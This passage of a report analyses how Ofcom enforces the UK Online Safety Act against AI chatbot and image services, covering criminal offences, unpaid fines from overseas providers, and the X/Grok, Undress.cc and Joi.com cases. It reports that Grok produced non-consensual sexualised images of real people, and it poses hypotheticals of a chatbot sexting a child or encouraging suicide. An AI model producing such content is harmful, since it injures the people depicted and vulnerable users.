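A company that fails to assess its chatbot's risks can face a large fine, but its managers cannot be imprisoned for that failure alone, because breaking the illegal content duties is not in itself a crime under the Act. The Act imposes criminal liability only for obstructing Ofcom's demands for information and for defying some of its final decisions. A criminal court, not Ofcom, decides these cases.

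#### Information offences

It can be an offence to ignore an information notice, knowingly or recklessly give false information, or destroy documents that Ofcom has demanded. Ofcom can require a company to name a senior manager who is responsible for its response to a notice. If the company commits an offence, that manager can also be guilty of one if they failed to take all reasonable steps to prevent it. The most serious information offences, including lying to Ofcom, carry up to two years in prison.

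Suppose the companion app's provider told Ofcom that it had tested the new model in March, although its safety manager knew there had been no test. Giving Ofcom that false answer could be a crime, even though failing to run the test was not.

#### Defying a confirmation decision

Section 138 makes it an offence to disobey certain requirements in a confirmation decision without a reasonable excuse. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. Whether the offence applies depends on the subject of the requirement and the kind of service.

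| Subject of the requirement | User-to-user service | Search service |
|---|---|---|
| CSEA content | Offence for some duties | No offence |
| Intimate images shared without consent | Offence | Offence |
| Protecting children from harmful lawful content | Offence for some duties | No offence |
| Illegal terrorism or fraud content | No offence | No offence |

The companion app's provider could be prosecuted under section 138 if it defied an Ofcom order to stop child abuse images from appearing in the app's gallery. If it defied an order to redo its risk assessment, it could be fined again but not prosecuted under that section. Pornography publishers can also commit the offence by defying requirements about age checks.

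An assistant regulated only as a search service could commit an offence by defying a requirement about intimate images, but not one about child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA). This difference is hard to justify. It arises because Parliament linked the CSEA offence only to section 10, which covers user-to-user services, but included the equivalent duties on search services when it added intimate images in 2026.

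Section 100 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* created the intimate image offence and the duty to remove reported intimate images within 48 hours. Both have been in force since 29 June 2026. The offence arises only when someone disobeys a confirmation decision they have received from Ofcom, so late removal is not automatically a crime.

The offence falls on the person who receives Ofcom's decision, usually the company, although Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026) calls this "personal criminal liability". A director or manager can also be guilty if the company committed the offence with their consent or connivance, or because of their neglect. An ordinary engineer who had no say in the company's response would be at much less risk.

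The provider of a chatbot that the Online Safety Act does not cover cannot commit the section 138 offence by failing to control illegal answers, because the provider has no duty that Ofcom can enforce. But suppliers of "nudification" tools, which make fake nude images of real people, can now be prosecuted under a different part of the 2026 Act, whether or not the Online Safety Act covers their service. The police and prosecutors handle those cases.

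### Collecting fines from companies abroad

The Act can apply to a company with no office in Britain, but collecting a fine from one can be harder. Schedule 13 lets Ofcom recover an unpaid fine through the UK courts, which works well against a large AI company with a British subsidiary, bank account or customers it wants to keep, but is much less useful against a small companion app company whose staff and money are all overseas.

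Ofcom would then need help from a foreign court, which may refuse. US courts generally do not enforce other countries' fines, and an American provider might also argue that its chatbot's answers were protected speech in the US, even if they were illegal in the UK. Prosecuting a manager who never visited the UK would be difficult too, because extradition usually requires the conduct to be a crime in both countries.

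Some companies do not cooperate with Ofcom. Its *Provisional Notice of Contravention* (2025) to the company behind 4chan, an American message board, accused it of failing to comply with two information requests. By contrast, Reed Smith records that First Time Videos, a pornography provider, paid an £80,000 fine and blocked UK users. Blocking UK users can end a continuing breach, but it does not cancel a fine for past breaches.

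Court orders are probably a greater threat than the fine to a chatbot company that will not pay. Ofcom does not need an American court's help to get an order against a payment firm or app store that does business in Britain. An order protects users but does not collect any money, and a small provider can return under a new name with the same model. Ofcom would then have to identify the new provider and show that the new service was also breaking the law.

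## What Ofcom's cases against AI services have shown

By early December 2026, Ofcom had not decided any case about illegal content made by an AI service. It appears to have announced only one investigation under the illegal content duties into a provider whose service includes a chatbot. That investigation, of X over Grok, was still open. Ofcom appears to have fined only one AI provider, the company behind a "nudify" site, and that fine was for breaking the rules on age checks for pornography.

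### X and Grok

Ofcom opened the case on 12 January 2026, a week after it first contacted X about the images. It aimed to establish whether the provider, X Internet Unlimited Company, had properly assessed the risk of illegal content, taken proportionate steps to prevent it, removed it quickly, and protected children from pornography. The case therefore covered duties on both illegal content and child protection from the start, under sections 9 to 12 and 20 to 22 of the Act.

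X owed these duties as a user-to-user service, but in February Ofcom said it could not investigate images made in the standalone Grok service. Ofcom continued to demand answers from xAI, but does not appear to have opened the age-check case it was considering at the time.

If a man had uploaded a colleague's photograph to the standalone service, asked Grok to undress her and kept the result on his phone, the Act would not have required xAI to prevent this or given the colleague a right to complain to xAI.

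Regulators can act against xAI under other laws. On 3 February the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, opened an investigation into both X and xAI. It is looking at whether the companies used personal data lawfully and built enough safeguards into Grok to prevent harmful altered images. Data protection law could help the woman in the photograph, because her picture is personal data, but it would do little about illegal text that named nobody, such as a terrorist manual.

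#### The evidence and the changes X made

Ofcom sent X legally binding requests for information in the week after it opened the case, and more followed. According to Ofcom's *Transparency notice*, its researchers also tested X, and Grok on X, in February and March, using accounts and devices Ofcom controlled. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, calls this a "behavioural audit". Such tests are useful because a company's written answers may describe how a chatbot should behave rather than what it does when someone asks for an illegal image. Ofcom's account of the case does not give the test results.

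X said on 15 January that it had taken measures to stop the Grok account from making intimate images of people. It is unclear how well they worked. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites Reuters for a finding that Grok still made sexualised images even when users said the people shown had not consented. The article does not say who ran the tests or when, and Ofcom's case summary does not include the finding.

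#### The October 2026 update

On 14 October, Ofcom narrowed the investigation to illegal content, including X's systems for reports and complaints about it. Ofcom had found that accounts X had not verified as adult could, in certain circumstances, still open pornography behind an age gate. It said this problem was not directly related to the reports about Grok that had led to the investigation. X fixed the problem when Ofcom raised it, and Ofcom stopped investigating X's duties to protect children without deciding whether X had broken them. It may return to those duties if new information emerges.

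Ofcom was still gathering evidence and considering whether it had reasonable grounds to believe that X had broken the law. The News International reported that the case had moved into a new phase in which Ofcom would decide whether X had met its duties, which made a decision sound closer than it was. Ofcom promised another update by the end of 2026. The case was still open at the start of December, and Ofcom does not appear to have published a decision since.

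The Ofcom update also covered X's handling of reports about hate and terrorist content. In May, X had promised to review such reports faster, to withhold UK access to accounts run by banned terrorist organisations, and to send Ofcom performance data every quarter for a year. The News International says that X met its speed targets in the first quarter, though Ofcom still had concerns about the content itself. Figueiredo (2026), in *X commitments on illegal content separate from Grok probe, UK regulator says*, reported that these promises were unrelated to the Grok investigation, so X's faster handling of terrorism reports is not evidence that it has dealt with Grok's images.

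### Undress.cc

Undress.cc was a "nudification" site that used AI to make people in photographs appear naked. Ofcom opened a case against its provider, Itai Tech, on 9 May 2025 under the age-check rule for pornography publishers (section 81 of the Act), not under the illegal content duties.

Ofcom's *Investigation whether Itai Tech Ltd has failed to comply* (2025) records that Ofcom sent the company an information notice on 24 June 2025 and that the company did not answer in time. Ofcom issued a provisional notice on 17 September, after which Itai Tech supplied the missing information. On 20 November, Ofcom fined the company £50,000 over age checks and £5,000 for the late answer. Itai Tech paid, and Ofcom closed the case on 15 January 2026.

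The company blocked UK users soon after the investigation began, and Ofcom took this into account when it set the fine. The block probably protected more people than an age check would have, because it also stopped UK adults from using the site, unless they hid their location.

But section 81 did not require the block. Itai Tech could have complied by checking ages properly and continuing to serve adults. The provider of a standalone tool could do the same today and still let an adult make a fake nude image of a neighbour without breaching any illegal content duty under the Act, though there might be grounds for a criminal case.

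### Joi.com

Joi.com offers companion chatbots with different characters. Its provider, Novi, had nearly 6.5 million monthly users worldwide in late 2025, according to SCL. Ofcom opened its case on 15 January 2026, three days after the one against X.

Ofcom's *Investigation into Novi Ltd’s compliance* (2026) also concerns age checks, but under a different part of the Act. It cites section 12, which requires user-to-user services to protect children from pornography and other harmful content, and section 36, which requires providers to keep a written record of whether children are likely to use their services. Ofcom suspected that Novi had neither effective age checks nor that record.

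The choice of section 12 suggests that Ofcom regards at least part of Joi.com as a user-to-user service. If so, Novi already has illegal content duties covering whatever its users share, but Ofcom has not accused it of breaking them.

A text-only rival with no sharing or web search would fall outside both sections and the age-check rule for pornography publishers. Even if it held an explicit sexual conversation with a 14-year-old, or encouraged that child to attempt suicide, Ofcom would have no duty under the Act to enforce against it.

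Ofcom does not appear to have announced a result from its investigation into Novi. As of 18 November, Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced investigation into Novi* recorded no further steps after the investigation opened.

### Illegal content cases against other services

Ofcom has used the illegal content duties more directly against services where people post images. In its *Investigation into the provider of Im.ge*, Ofcom provisionally found that the image-sharing service had failed to carry out a suitable risk assessment under section 9. It also proposed to use section 134 to treat the service as if its assessment had found a high risk of child abuse images.

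Ofcom could use the same approach against a chatbot platform with a public gallery if the provider had ignored the risk of child abuse images. The approach would not work against a standalone image generator, because section 9 does not apply to it.

In September 2026, Ofcom began a programme on intimate images shared without consent. It focuses on whether pornography and messaging services use hash matching to recognise known images. Ofcom's recommendation to use hash matching took effect on 30 September. By 26 October, according to Ofcom's *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026), it had contacted 25 high-risk services and opened investigations into the providers of two pornography services, which it did not name. Several of the 25 had begun to introduce hash matching, and several had blocked UK users.

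These cases rest only on the illegal content duties of user-to-user services. Those duties could help a woman whose fake nude has spread from one site to another, but would not help if a standalone tool made the picture for one person.

### Actual fines and durations

The Act caps fines but sets no deadline for finishing an investigation, so the best way to judge the speed of one is to compare it with other cases. One such case is against 8579 LLC, which runs several pornography sites and received one of Ofcom's larger fines. Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications issued provisional determination against 8579 LLC* gives the dates of the case.

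| Case | Main subject | Time to provisional notice | Time to fine | Total fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undress.cc | Age checks | 19 weeks | 28 weeks | £55,000 |
| 8579 LLC | Age checks | 16 weeks | 30 weeks | £1.4 million |
| Joi.com | Age checks | None announced after 44 weeks | None | None |
| X | Illegal content | None announced after 47 weeks | None | None |

The maximum fine for any provider is at least £18 million, so the £55,000 that Itai Tech paid was at most 0.3% of what Ofcom could have imposed. The total for 8579 LLC was at most 8% of the maximum. A small percentage does not prove that a fine was too low, because Ofcom must keep fines proportionate and £55,000 may be a lot for a small site.

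Providers that comply during a case tend to face smaller penalties. Antoniou compared 8579 LLC with Kick Online, which ran one main service, introduced proper age checks before Ofcom concluded its case, and received a lower fine. 8579 LLC ran several sites and was still breaking the rules, so Ofcom (2026) also threatened it with a penalty of £1,000 a day. By the same logic, X might expect a lower fine if its changes to Grok worked.

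### Do overseas providers pay or leave?

In a letter of 6 October 2026 to a Lords committee, Oliver Griffiths, who leads Ofcom's online safety work, wrote that Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers. The fines came to more than £7 million, less than half the maximum fine for a single small company. Only two of the providers had paid, and they had paid £135,000 between them, under 2% of the total.

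That sum consists of Itai Tech's £55,000 and an £80,000 fine on First Time Videos, a pornography company. Both companies also blocked UK users. First Time Videos told Ofcom it would introduce proper age checks.

The provider of another pornography site, fapello.com, blocked UK users after Ofcom began formal action. Ofcom (2026) still fined the provider £630,000 in July, including £30,000 for answering an information request late. It cannot have been one of the two providers that had paid by October.

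Leaving the UK can cost a provider less than paying a fine, because Ofcom cannot ask a court to make payment firms stop serving a provider only because its fine is unpaid. Griffiths wrote that some providers had deliberately set themselves up to avoid enforcement, for example by registering in countries that ask companies for little information. He asked for the power to seek court orders over unpaid fines, and for orders that could extend to copies of a site without a new hearing.

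A small companion app run from abroad could behave like these pornography sites. Griffiths expected larger companies to be more likely to pay. That is plausible, but there is little evidence yet of how a large AI company would respond, because Ofcom has focused its early enforcement on small services.

### Has Ofcom been too slow?

Complaints about Ofcom's handling of X began before the Grok images. In November 2025, more than 30 MPs and peers wrote to Ofcom asking for an urgent investigation of X (PoliticsHome's *Ofcom launches formal investigation*). When the case opened, Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said that the public and the victims would "not accept any delay" (Roch Valley Radio's *Ofcom investigating X*). Nearly 11 months after opening the case, Ofcom had not announced even a provisional finding.

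Sir Jeremy Wright told the Communications and Digital Committee in November that the Act "allows for more action than the regulator is prepared to take". Lorna Woods had also expected Ofcom to go further without explicit instructions in the legislation, but she thought it was too early to judge the results because enforcement was just beginning.

Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, acknowledged to the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee that people saw Ofcom as "slow or legalistic". He pointed to the time Ofcom had spent writing codes, and said it would not take foolish risks with important legal cases. Meta, TikTok and X had sent 50 lawyers to court that week. He said Ofcom had not known what Grok did until it investigated. In February, Ofcom had said that investigations typically take months and that a fair process helps its decisions "stick".

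The first illegal content codes had been in force for almost ten months when Ofcom opened its case against X, so the argument about codes does not explain the delay.

X's right to reply explains less than it seems to, because that right comes after a provisional notice. Ofcom had not reached that stage.

Ofcom has a better argument about evidence, because the images, though public, do not by themselves prove that X's systems fell short of what was proportionate. Ofcom has to find out what X knew about the risk, what safeguards it had and how quickly it removed the images. It may also have to decide whether the Grok account's posts count as user-generated content. If Ofcom lost an appeal on that point, other chatbot providers could use the ruling against it.

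The delay over Joi.com is harder to defend, because it is much simpler to establish whether a site has effective age checks and whether its provider has kept a written record. Ofcom took 19 weeks to reach a provisional view on Undress.cc, even though Itai Tech had ignored its information notice. Due process alone does not explain the difference, though Ofcom may have unpublished reasons, such as a dispute over whether Joi.com is really a user-to-user service.

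The time Ofcom takes to reach a decision also overstates how long people went without any protection. X announced its changes to Grok within three days of the investigation opening, and Itai Tech blocked UK users months before Ofcom fined it. An investigation can change a company's behaviour before Ofcom proves anything. But if a company makes changes without a finding against it, other providers do not learn what the law requires of them, and outsiders cannot easily check whether the changes worked.

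Some of the slowness comes from the Act itself. Griffiths wrote that an interim court order in practice requires a similar level of evidence to a full one. He suggested a lower threshold for urgent court orders, and a new power for Ofcom to require a provider to act immediately when there is a serious risk of harm. With that power, Ofcom might have been able to make X restrict the Grok account in early January instead of waiting for it to act. But Ofcom could not have used the power to stop the standalone Grok service from making illegal images.
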